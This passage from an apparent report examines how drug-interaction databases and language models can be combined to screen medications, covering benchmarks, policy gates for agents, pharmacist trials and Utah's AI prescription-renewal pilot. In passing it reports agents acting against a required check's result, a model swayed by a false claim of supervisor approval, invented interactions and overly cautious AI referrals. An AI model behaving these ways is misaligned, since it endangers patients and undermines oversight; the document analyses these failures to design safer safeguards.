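Drug databases also record which enzymes, transporters and targets each drug interacts with, so a program can make more specific inferences about pairs that aren't listed. Clarithromycin, for example, inhibits CYP3A4, the main enzyme that breaks down simvastatin. If a newly approved drug is recorded as a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor, the program can infer that it may also interact with simvastatin, even if nobody has yet given the two together.

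Liang and colleagues searched DrugBank for enzymes, transporters and targets shared by drugs that are known to interact. About 30% of the interactions had a shared enzyme or transporter with compatible roles, and another 4% had a shared target. If unrecorded interactions are similar, a program that followed these links perfectly would find only about a third of those interactions.

For example, it would miss aspirin and warfarin, one of the best-known dangerous pairs. Aspirin stops platelets from clumping, while warfarin reduces the liver's supply of clotting factors. Both raise the risk of bleeding, but through separate pathways, and they share no entity in DrugBank's records.

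A shared enzyme or transporter can also be a misleading explanation for an interaction. Pharmacology graduates reviewed 131 interactions that the software had attributed to one, and a third expert settled disagreements. They agreed with 102 (78%). In most of the others, the drugs did share an enzyme, but it was not clearly the cause. All 131 pairs were known to interact, so the review does not show how often the same reasoning would raise a false alarm about a harmless pair.

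### Predicting interactions for new drugs

Machine-learned predictors try to cover unlisted drug pairs by learning patterns from the pairs that databases already list. Their published accuracy is often very high, but it depends heavily on whether the drugs appeared in the training data. If clarithromycin appears there in hundreds of interacting pairs, a model can do well by predicting an interaction for every pair that includes it, but this doesn't work for a new drug.

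Liang and colleagues separated the two cases by splitting the drugs into two groups. They trained models on pairs within the first group, then tested them on other pairs from that group and on pairs from the second. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random interacting pair above a random unrecorded one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Main input | Both drugs seen in training | Both drugs new |
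|---|---|---|---|
| MKG-FENN | Biological links and chemical structure | 0.999 | 0.563 |
| DeepDDI | Similarity of chemical structures | 0.997 | 0.672 |
| TextDDI | Written descriptions of the drugs | 0.996 | 0.658 |
| EmerGNN | Biological links | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trained for the task | Drug names and biological links | 0.916 | 0.764 |

The method with the best score on familiar drugs was the worst on new ones. *Benchmarking drug-drug interaction prediction methods* (2024) had similarly found that most of the ten methods it tested got much worse on new drugs, while methods that used language models or text about the drugs looked more robust.

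The small Llama model found 89% to 93% of the interactions between new drugs that shared an enzyme, transporter or target, but only 40% to 62% of the interactions between those that didn't. It therefore does best where a program that follows these links could already help, and worst on pairs like aspirin and warfarin. The model seems to use the links, because when Liang and colleagues hid the names of the shared enzymes and transporters, its AUC on interactions with those links fell by 8 points.

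Even these results may be too favourable for a truly new drug. The test drugs were all approved and were absent only from the extra training data, so the underlying language model could have already read about them. Liang and colleagues checked for this by hiding drug names and comparing older drugs with newer ones, and found no sign that older drugs had an advantage.

The proportion of interactions a model finds can be misleading on its own. MKG-FENN found essentially all the interactions between new drugs, but only because it predicted an interaction for 99.96% of the pairs.

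De Vito, Ferrucci and Angelakis (2025) report much higher scores in *LLMs for Drug-Drug Interaction Prediction*. They tested 18 language models on drug pairs from DrugBank, giving each model the drugs' structures, target genes and target organisms. Without extra training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate at 74%, but it missed 46% of the interactions. After training on 1,000 examples, Phi-3.5, a small model, found 97.8% of the interactions in 13 outside datasets.

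De Vito and colleagues picked the pairs at random and did not hold any drugs out of training, so their result is not evidence about new drugs. Their "no interaction" examples were pairs that no database listed. Many of these probably involved obscure drugs, so a model could have gained accuracy by recognising which drugs are well studied.

Phi-3.5 averaged 88.1% accuracy on the outside datasets, although the abstract gives 91.9%. With equal numbers of listed and unlisted pairs, 88.1% means that it wrongly flagged about 22% of the unlisted ones, which would be about ten false alarms for a patient with 45 harmless pairs. A much simpler statistical model that used only the drugs' target genes was more accurate overall (91.8%) but found fewer of the interactions (92.5%).

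*DDIAgents* (Shen, Fu and Liu, 2026) uses several language model agents to choose which of 86 types of interaction a pair of drugs has. A planner picks experts, such as a pharmacist and a pharmacologist, and decides which evidence each one sees. Another agent then combines their analyses or asks for a further round. The researchers split the drugs by approval date, which is closer to clinical practice.

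The system chose the right type of interaction 55.8% of the time when one drug in the pair was new and 38.2% of the time when both were, the best results among the 15 methods compared. Every pair tested had an interaction, so these figures don't show how often the system would wrongly report one for a pair that has none. It took about 13 seconds per pair, so checking all 45 pairs for a patient on ten drugs, one at a time, would take nearly ten minutes.

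### What authority a prediction should have

These error rates are a good reason not to store a prediction as an ordinary database entry. A curated entry cites a study or case report that a pharmacist can read, and usually recommends what to do. A prediction comes with a score, and DDIAgents' explanation may describe the wrong type of interaction. Shen and colleagues intend their system for decision support and want people to verify its output.

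The agent should also treat a prediction that two drugs interact differently from a prediction that they don't. If a model flags an unassessed pair, the agent can ask a clinician or order an extra blood test, which does little harm if the model is wrong. If the model predicts no interaction, the agent should still treat the pair as unknown, because the best model above missed about a third of the interactions between new drugs, and the models learned from data in which untested pairs count as harmless.

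The boundary between established facts and predictions is not completely sharp, because curated databases also contain inferences, such as some of the entries whose evidence is only "fair". A model's prediction could be ranked one level below "fair", in a separate field that names the model and the date. Without that field, a later editor might mistake the prediction for an established fact, or a later training run might use it as one.

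### Policies over whole action paths

A better table of pairs would not catch the agent that reads a database and then emails a stranger. Kaptein and colleagues propose policies that look at everything the agent has done so far. Each policy is a function

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a score from 0 to 1

where A is the agent's identity, P is the list of steps it has completed, s\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record shared between all the organisation's agents. The score is meant to be the probability that the action breaks the policy.

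Every data source has a sensitivity level, and the policy against data leaks records the highest level the agent has read. When the agent tries to send something outside the organisation, the score is that level divided by the maximum. On a five-level scale, an agent that has read level 3 data gets 0.6 for an outgoing email, and one that has read nothing sensitive gets 0. Other policies require a human approval, or a check for personal data, earlier in the path.

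The gate can keep a few facts, such as the highest sensitivity level so far and whether a person has approved the action, and update them as the agent works, so it doesn't have to reread the whole history at each step. A hazard that arises from a sequence of actions can then be treated like any other missing fact, because the gate can judge the email correctly if the record includes the earlier database read.

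The same approach could work in the other domains. For example, an agent might prescribe a painkiller on Monday, an ACE inhibitor on Wednesday and a diuretic on Friday. Checking the current medication list on Friday would find all three, provided that each order had been added to it.

To combine several policies, Kaptein and colleagues use

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

so scores of 0.6 and 0.1 give 0.64. This is the probability that at least one policy is broken only if the policies are independent. Two policies that react to the same database read would count it twice. The scores themselves also need calibration, which the paper lists as an open problem. Nothing in the leak policy establishes that 60% of emails with a score of 0.6 are really leaks.

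Kaptein and colleagues present no experiments, so the best evidence that history helps comes from the ActPlane experiment described earlier. ActPlane also worked at a lower level of the system than the tools it outperformed, so history probably explains only part of its lead.

A path policy still works only if someone foresaw the pattern. If nobody has labelled a new data source with a sensitivity level, the leak policy may treat reading it as harmless, which is the original no-match problem again. Giving unlabelled sources the highest level would close that gap, though the gate would stop many legitimate emails at first. The policy also misses emails that an agent sends with a script it wrote itself, unless the gate covers the network as well as the agent's tools.

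## How should a checker's verdict and a model's judgment be combined?

Hazard tables miss dangers that nobody has entered, and models miss some that textbooks have listed for decades. An agent can use both, but the developer then has to decide what happens when only one of them flags an action. There are four main options:

- Block the action if either the checker or the model flags it.
- Block it only if both flag it.
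- Follow the checker where it has an entry and the model everywhere else.
- Pass the checker's alerts to the model and let it decide which ones to keep.

### The arithmetic

In a made-up example, an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 100 of which are dangerous. The checker flags 60 of the dangerous actions and 5% of the 9,900 safe ones. The model flags 70 of the dangerous actions and 3% of the safe ones.

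If the checker's and the model's errors are independent, the chance that both miss a dangerous action is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so at least one of them flags 88 of the 100 dangerous actions. The chance that neither flags a safe action is 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.9215, so about 777 safe actions cause a false alarm.

The checker and the model may tend to miss the same dangers, though. The third column of the table assumes that the model misses 24 (60%) of the 40 dangers that the checker misses. The model still misses 30 in total, so it misses only 6 of the 60 that the checker catches. Every column assumes that false alarms are independent.

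| Arrangement | Dangers caught, independent errors | Dangers caught, overlapping errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 60 | 60 | 495 |
| Model alone | 70 | 70 | 297 |
| Block if either flags | 88 | 76 | 777 |
| Block only if both flag | 42 | 54 | 15 |

In their simplest forms, the other two options give the same results as these. A forbid-list has entries only for hazards, so following the checker where it has an entry means blocking whatever it flags and letting the model decide the rest, which is the same as blocking an action if either one flags it.

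The result changes if the checker can also return "safe". Suppose it clears half of the safe actions that it doesn't flag, so the model never judges them. False alarms then fall from 777 to about 636. If it also wrongly clears 4 of the 40 dangers it doesn't flag, about 3 that the model would have caught get through, and the number of dangers caught drops from 88 to 85. Allen and Hatfield's faster version of sanctions screening worked this way, with fuzzy matching deciding the clear cases and a language model deciding the rest.

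Letting the model delete the checker's alerts has the same effect as blocking an action only when both flag it, provided that the model judges each action as it would have without the alert. In practice, the model may do better because it can read the evidence in the alert. In Huyut's sanctions test, three models decided which alerts to clear, and each wrongly cleared only about 2% of the listed people. But the model reviews only the actions that the checker flagged, so in this example it can't catch more than 60 of the dangers.

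### Why errors coincide

If the checker and the model make independent errors, adding the checker brings 18 more catches and 480 more false alarms, or about 27 false alarms per extra catch. If their errors overlap, it brings only 6 more catches, or 80 false alarms per extra catch. How much their errors overlap therefore matters as much as how accurate the checker and the model each are.

A checker and a model will probably miss some of the same hazards, because database editors compile their entries from journals and drug labels, and models train on many of the same texts. If nobody has published a report of an interaction, neither has a source for it. The two may also share inputs. If a clinic's record omits the clarithromycin that a patient got elsewhere, neither can detect its interaction with the simvastatin she is renewing.

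Other errors have different causes. A lookup can fail on a misspelt drug name that a model may recognise easily. A model can overlook one of the 105 pairs in a list of fifteen drugs, while a program checks every pair. A model can also learn from a clinical note that the patient has started a herbal remedy, which may be missing from the coded medication list.

A developer can measure how much the checker's and the model's errors overlap by running both on the same dangerous cases and counting how many of the checker's misses the model catches. In the example, the model would catch 28 of 40 if the errors are independent and 16 of 40 if they overlap. Testing the model alone would show a 70% catch rate in both situations.

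### ClinicalKey AI and Lexidrug

*Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening* compared a model, ClinicalKey AI, with a database, Lexidrug, on 280 clinically important drug pairs. ClinicalKey AI retrieves passages from the medical literature of its publisher, Elsevier, and writes an answer from them. Editors at Wolters Kluwer maintain Lexidrug.

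For more than 99% of the drug pairs, the two agreed on whether one drug changes the other's level in the body or the drugs' effects combine. There were only two categories to choose from, and shared mistakes counted as agreement. They also agreed that patients should not take simvastatin with a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor. They disagreed much more about what to do and how good the evidence was.

| | ClinicalKey AI | Lexidrug |
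|---|---|---|
| Avoid the combination | 174 pairs | 110 pairs |
| Modify the treatment | 32 pairs | 108 pairs |
| Evidence rated "high" | 85% | 23.5% |
| Names an alternative drug | 278 pairs | 150 pairs |

Blocking every drug combination that either ClinicalKey AI or Lexidrug lists as "avoid" would stop 174 combinations, and blocking only those that both list would stop 110, assuming ClinicalKey AI's list includes all of Lexidrug's. A clinician could manage many of the 64 pairs that only ClinicalKey AI lists. For example, drugs that suppress stomach acid can reduce the absorption of some cancer pills by 40% to 60%, and ClinicalKey AI often classified the combination as "avoid". Avoiding it could leave a patient with untreated stomach symptoms or a less effective cancer drug.

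Lexidrug served as one of the reference standards, so the comparison can't show which source gave better advice for these pairs. Some of ClinicalKey AI's warnings may rest on newer research. The prompt also didn't describe a patient, which may have encouraged worst-case answers. The study is a preprint, not yet peer reviewed, and it did not test whether the alternative drugs were suitable.

The model's evidence ratings are the least useful part of its output. The preprint suggests that ClinicalKey AI treats a detailed article in a respected journal as strong evidence, even if the article describes only a few cases. A program that settled disagreements by following whichever source reported stronger evidence would then usually follow the model, only because its ratings were too high. Any evidence ratings a developer uses should come from the database's editors.

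### Pharmacists working with a model

Two trials tested whether a model helps pharmacists find prescribing errors. Neither compared a model with a conventional interaction checker, so they are indirect evidence about how to combine the two. They do show how much of a second source's knowledge is used when someone else makes the final decision.

Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, wrote 40 fictional patient cases across 16 specialties and planted 91 errors adapted from a Singapore hospital's intervention and error reports. A typical patient had 13 medication orders. Six pharmacists reviewed some cases unaided and others with notes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now long out of date. An answer counted only if it identified the problem, proposed an acceptable remedy and posed no significant risk to the patient.

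| | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Pharmacist with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 46% | 51% | 61% |
| Errors that could cause serious harm | about 44% | 52% | 66% |

The 44% follows from the published claim that the model raised accuracy on these errors by half. The overall differences between the three conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), and only 29 errors could cause serious harm.

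If the pharmacists and the model had missed errors independently, and the pharmacists had accepted every correct suggestion, together they would have found about 1 − 0.54 × 0.49 = 74% of the errors, but they found 61%. Some of the gap may come from both missing the same errors, and some from pharmacists rejecting good suggestions. Those rejections are understandable, because only about 35% of the problems the model raised were among those the expert panel had identified.

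*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes software that combines a lookup with a model. The software finds each drug by its code in a table of 583 package inserts, the official leaflets that describe a drug's uses and risks. It then adds the relevant text to the prompt of Qwen3-14B, a small open model that runs on the hospital's own server. If a drug isn't in the table, the software flags it for a pharmacist, which is the right way to handle a missing match.

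Two junior pharmacists at a teaching hospital in Shanghai reviewed 213 real outpatient prescriptions, 62 of which senior pharmacists had judged inappropriate. Each prescription got one review without the model's alerts and one with them.

| Reviewer | Errors found, of 62 | False alarms on 151 appropriate prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 34 | 9 |
| Model alone | 62 | 15 |
| Pharmacist with model | 61 | 5 |

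The model's help also cut the average review time from 2.3 minutes to 1.1. The results are much better than those of Ong and colleagues, but the task was easier. The median prescription had two drugs, and 51 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions had a drug that did not fit the recorded diagnosis. None had a significant drug interaction or a confirmed contraindication, so the trial can't show whether the model would catch either.

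There are signs that interactions would be harder. Without the package inserts, the model made false claims about 42 of the prescriptions, and 16 of these claims were invented interactions. With the inserts, it made false claims about 10, but 8 of those concerned interactions. By contrast, Ong and colleagues found retrieval did not help their best model, whose accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. They searched their documents by similarity of meaning, while Liu and colleagues looked up exact codes. The models and tasks also differed, so this only weakly suggests that exact lookups work better.

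The Shanghai trial also measured how well the pharmacists filtered alerts. They dismissed 11 of the model's 77 alerts. Ten of those were false alarms and one was real. They accepted the other five false alarms, but senior pharmacists later decided that three of these were real errors.

With the model's help, the pharmacists reported 66 problem prescriptions, the same as the number of alerts they accepted, so they added none of their own. This did no harm here because the model had flagged all 62 prescriptions that actually had problems. But it fits Liu and colleagues' warning that busy pharmacists may stop examining prescriptions without an alert, in which case they would also miss any problem the model missed.

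The share of bad prescriptions was also high, at 29%. If 1% were bad, as in the invented example, a model with the same error rates would raise about 983 false alarms for every 100 real errors. A pharmacist who dismissed two-thirds of the false alarms would still pass on more than 300.

### Deferring to a wrong result

Extra information can also make a reviewer worse. In Ong and colleagues' study, pharmacists' accuracy at finding wrong doses fell from 52% when they worked alone to 43% when they had the model's notes. The researchers compare this with an earlier study in which inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists less accurate.

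A model given a wrong or incomplete result by a checker could make the same mistake. The closest evidence is a test by Rayeed and colleagues, in which models did worse on contraindications missing from a drug's label when they were given the label than when they were given general prose. The models may have taken the omission as a sign that the drug was safe, though the already low scores make this uncertain.

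Models can also ignore a correct result. In *HANDBOOK.md*, some agents ran a required check and then acted against its result. Ong and colleagues suggest that models may resist retrieved text that conflicts with their training, which could explain why retrieval didn't help in their trial.

None of these experiments planted wrong verdicts in a checker's output and measured how often the model followed them. A developer could do this with a set of cases whose correct answers pharmacists have agreed on. The model would judge each case three times: once with no verdict, once with the correct verdict and once with the opposite one. If it followed nearly all the verdicts, including the wrong ones, its judgment would add little protection against the checker's errors. If it rejected many correct verdicts, letting it overrule the checker would be unsafe. The test should include false "no interaction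 found" messages, since those are the errors a checker with missing entries makes most often.

The model can judge an action before it sees the checker's verdict, and software can then combine the two answers. This keeps an error in the verdict from causing an error in the model's judgment, though both can still be wrong where the literature has gaps.

### Letting the model object but not overrule

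One simple policy is to block every action the checker flags and let the model block others. In the example, this catches 88 dangers if the checker's and model's errors are independent and 76 if they overlap. It can't catch fewer than the 60 that the checker catches alone.

Security is a strong reason for the one-way policy, because a planted instruction that sways the model can't remove the checker's block. PolicyGuard's model, which could approve calls on its own, sometimes gave in when a customer falsely claimed a supervisor's approval. Under the one-way policy, an attacker could still talk the model out of its own objections or cause needless blocks.

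People are also more likely to notice when a model wrongly blocks a prescription than when it wrongly removes an alert, because a patient or clinician will probably complain about the block. If the alert is removed, the order goes through like any other, and people may never connect a later injury to the missing alert.

Proving that a model removes alerts safely takes a lot of data. The pharmacists in Shanghai dismissed 1 of 62 real alerts, or 1.6%, but the 95% confidence interval reaches almost 9%. To show with 95% confidence that a filter wrongly dismisses fewer than 1% of real alerts, a developer would need about 300 real alerts with no wrong dismissals, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A hospital may take years to see 300 real alerts for rare and deadly drug combinations.

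The one-way policy burdens reviewers most where most alerts are wrong or unimportant. Physicians override up to 95% of interaction alerts in some studies, often for good reasons. In the example, 495 of the checker's 555 alerts are false. The one-way policy keeps all of these and adds about 282 more false alerts, so a reviewer would face 865 flags, of which only 88 are real. If tired reviewers acted on fewer than 68% of the real ones, they would stop fewer than 60 dangers, which is fewer than attentive reviewers would stop with the checker alone.

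Needless blocks also hurt patients. An agent that refuses to renew a blood pressure drug because of a trivial interaction may leave the patient without treatment. The one-way policy doesn't prevent this, even if the model correctly classifies the alert as trivial.

Whether to let the model remove alerts therefore depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the model's errors are independent of the checker's, the model would dismiss 498 of the checker's 555 alerts, 480 correctly and 18 wrongly. Dismissing them is worthwhile only if a missed danger is less than about 27 times as bad as a false alarm, which is plausible for alerts about duplicate vitamins but not for alerts about combinations that could kill.

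If the model's errors overlap with the checker's, the model would wrongly dismiss only 6 alerts, and the break-even ratio rises to 80. Such a model is therefore better at filtering the checker's alerts but worse at raising objections the checker missed. Developers can measure the overlap to decide which job suits the model.

A hospital could apply the one-way policy to its most severe rules and let the model move minor alerts to a log. Staff would check a random sample of the log, as Huyut recommends for cleared sanctions alerts, to estimate how often the model was wrong to move an alert there. They couldn't do this if the system deleted the alerts.

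When a rule often raises false alarms, it is better to change the rule than to rely on the model to override it each time. Suppose the model keeps disputing an alert about atorvastatin and clarithromycin because the patients take less than 20 mg of atorvastatin. A pharmacist could confirm that threshold, add it to the rule, and test the new version on old orders. The checker would then stop raising the alert for everyone below the threshold, and an auditor could see who made the change and why. Because a person approves the model's suggested exception once, nobody has to trust the model's judgment on each order.

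People are still needed when the checker and the model disagree and neither option is clearly safe. According to Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026), pharmacists' answers to 30 drug questions scored higher than those of five AI chatbots, four of them built for health care. But people can resolve only a limited number of disagreements. In the example, the checker and the model disagree on 808 actions, only 46 of which are dangerous.

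### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a permitted-drug list, a model and physician review together on real patients. Doctronic, a telehealth company, runs an AI system that renews prescriptions for Utah residents under a 12-month agreement it signed with the state in October 2025 (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). The system, which went live in January 2026, can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

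The agreement allows renewals only for listed drugs. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in JAMA Health Forum, reports that the list has 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Simvastatin is on the list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) states that the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

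A patient first proves her identity and photographs her prescription label or pill bottle. The software then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a service that provides pharmacy dispensing records. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise, the AI asks about her condition, side effects, allergies, recent tests and other medicines, and either approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician. The agreement lists a drug interaction review among the AI's tasks but names no interaction database. If the model does this review from memory, it has the weaknesses described earlier.

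Physician review gets lighter as the pilot proceeds:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before a renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

In every phase, patients can ask for a physician and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one. But phase one is the only phase in which a physician has to approve the renewal before the patient can get the drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample, which would be a much weaker check than the agreement requires.

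Sampling is a poor way to find rare dangers. Suppose that 1 renewal in 500 is harmful and the system issues 1,000 a month. A 5% monthly sample would contain 50 renewals and have about a 10% chance of including a harmful one. Even if it did, the patient may have taken the drug for weeks by then.

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The table shows the published percentages as cases per 100 requests.

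| AI's decision | Physician's view | Cases per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as lab results | 6 |
| Refer to a physician | Agreed | 19 |
| Refer to a physician | Overly cautious | 9 |

For every 100 requests, the physicians added about 6 objections and removed about 9 that the AI had raised. Without review before the prescriptions were issued, those 6 renewals would have gone straight to the pharmacy. The physicians had mostly asked for more information, so the renewals were not necessarily dangerous.

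The state also reported a higher agreement rate of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the rate. A second physician might also have objected to some of the renewals that the first approved. Accepting a renewal if either physician approves it is the same rule as blocking an action only if both the checker and the model object, which catches the fewest dangers.

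The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. Utah has begun an independent evaluation. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. Because there were so few patients and a physician approved every renewal, the absence of serious incidents is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone.

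According to the same page, outside testers found potential weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system, but hard stops prevent it from dispensing controlled substances. The main advantage of a fixed list is that a patient who fools the model about her symptoms can get a renewal she shouldn't have only for a drug on the list.

The list doesn't make up for missing facts about the patient, such as kidney function, blood pressure, new diagnoses or hospital discharge notes, which a dispensing record doesn't reliably include. The memorandum cites metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, as an example of a drug for which kidney tests matter. It recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full health record or have a free telehealth appointment, but would let them decline both. The office argues that pharmacists and telehealth services already renew prescriptions without full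 records. It also concedes that a pharmacist talks with the patient face to face, and that missing records matter most in long-term treatment.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill in phase one. The pilot continued, and Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in phase one about seven months after it began.

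The criticism led to proposals for stricter rules. In the memorandum, the office proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and the rest of its class from the list. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, it proposed fixed questions before every refill about bleeding, planned surgery and new painkillers such as ibuprofen. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The model can't override these objections, which target drugs for which a missed danger is especially harmful. Slides from the State of Utah show that one drug was removed from the list.

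Doctronic may also make the AI less cautious. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians judged some referrals unnecessary. The state says it is not rushing to reduce overcaution. Tuning a model can change its decisions on every drug, including those no physician complained about, while a change to the list affects only the drugs named. Before any tuned version goes live, Doctronic should run it on all past cases in which physicians agreed with a referral and count how many it would now approve.
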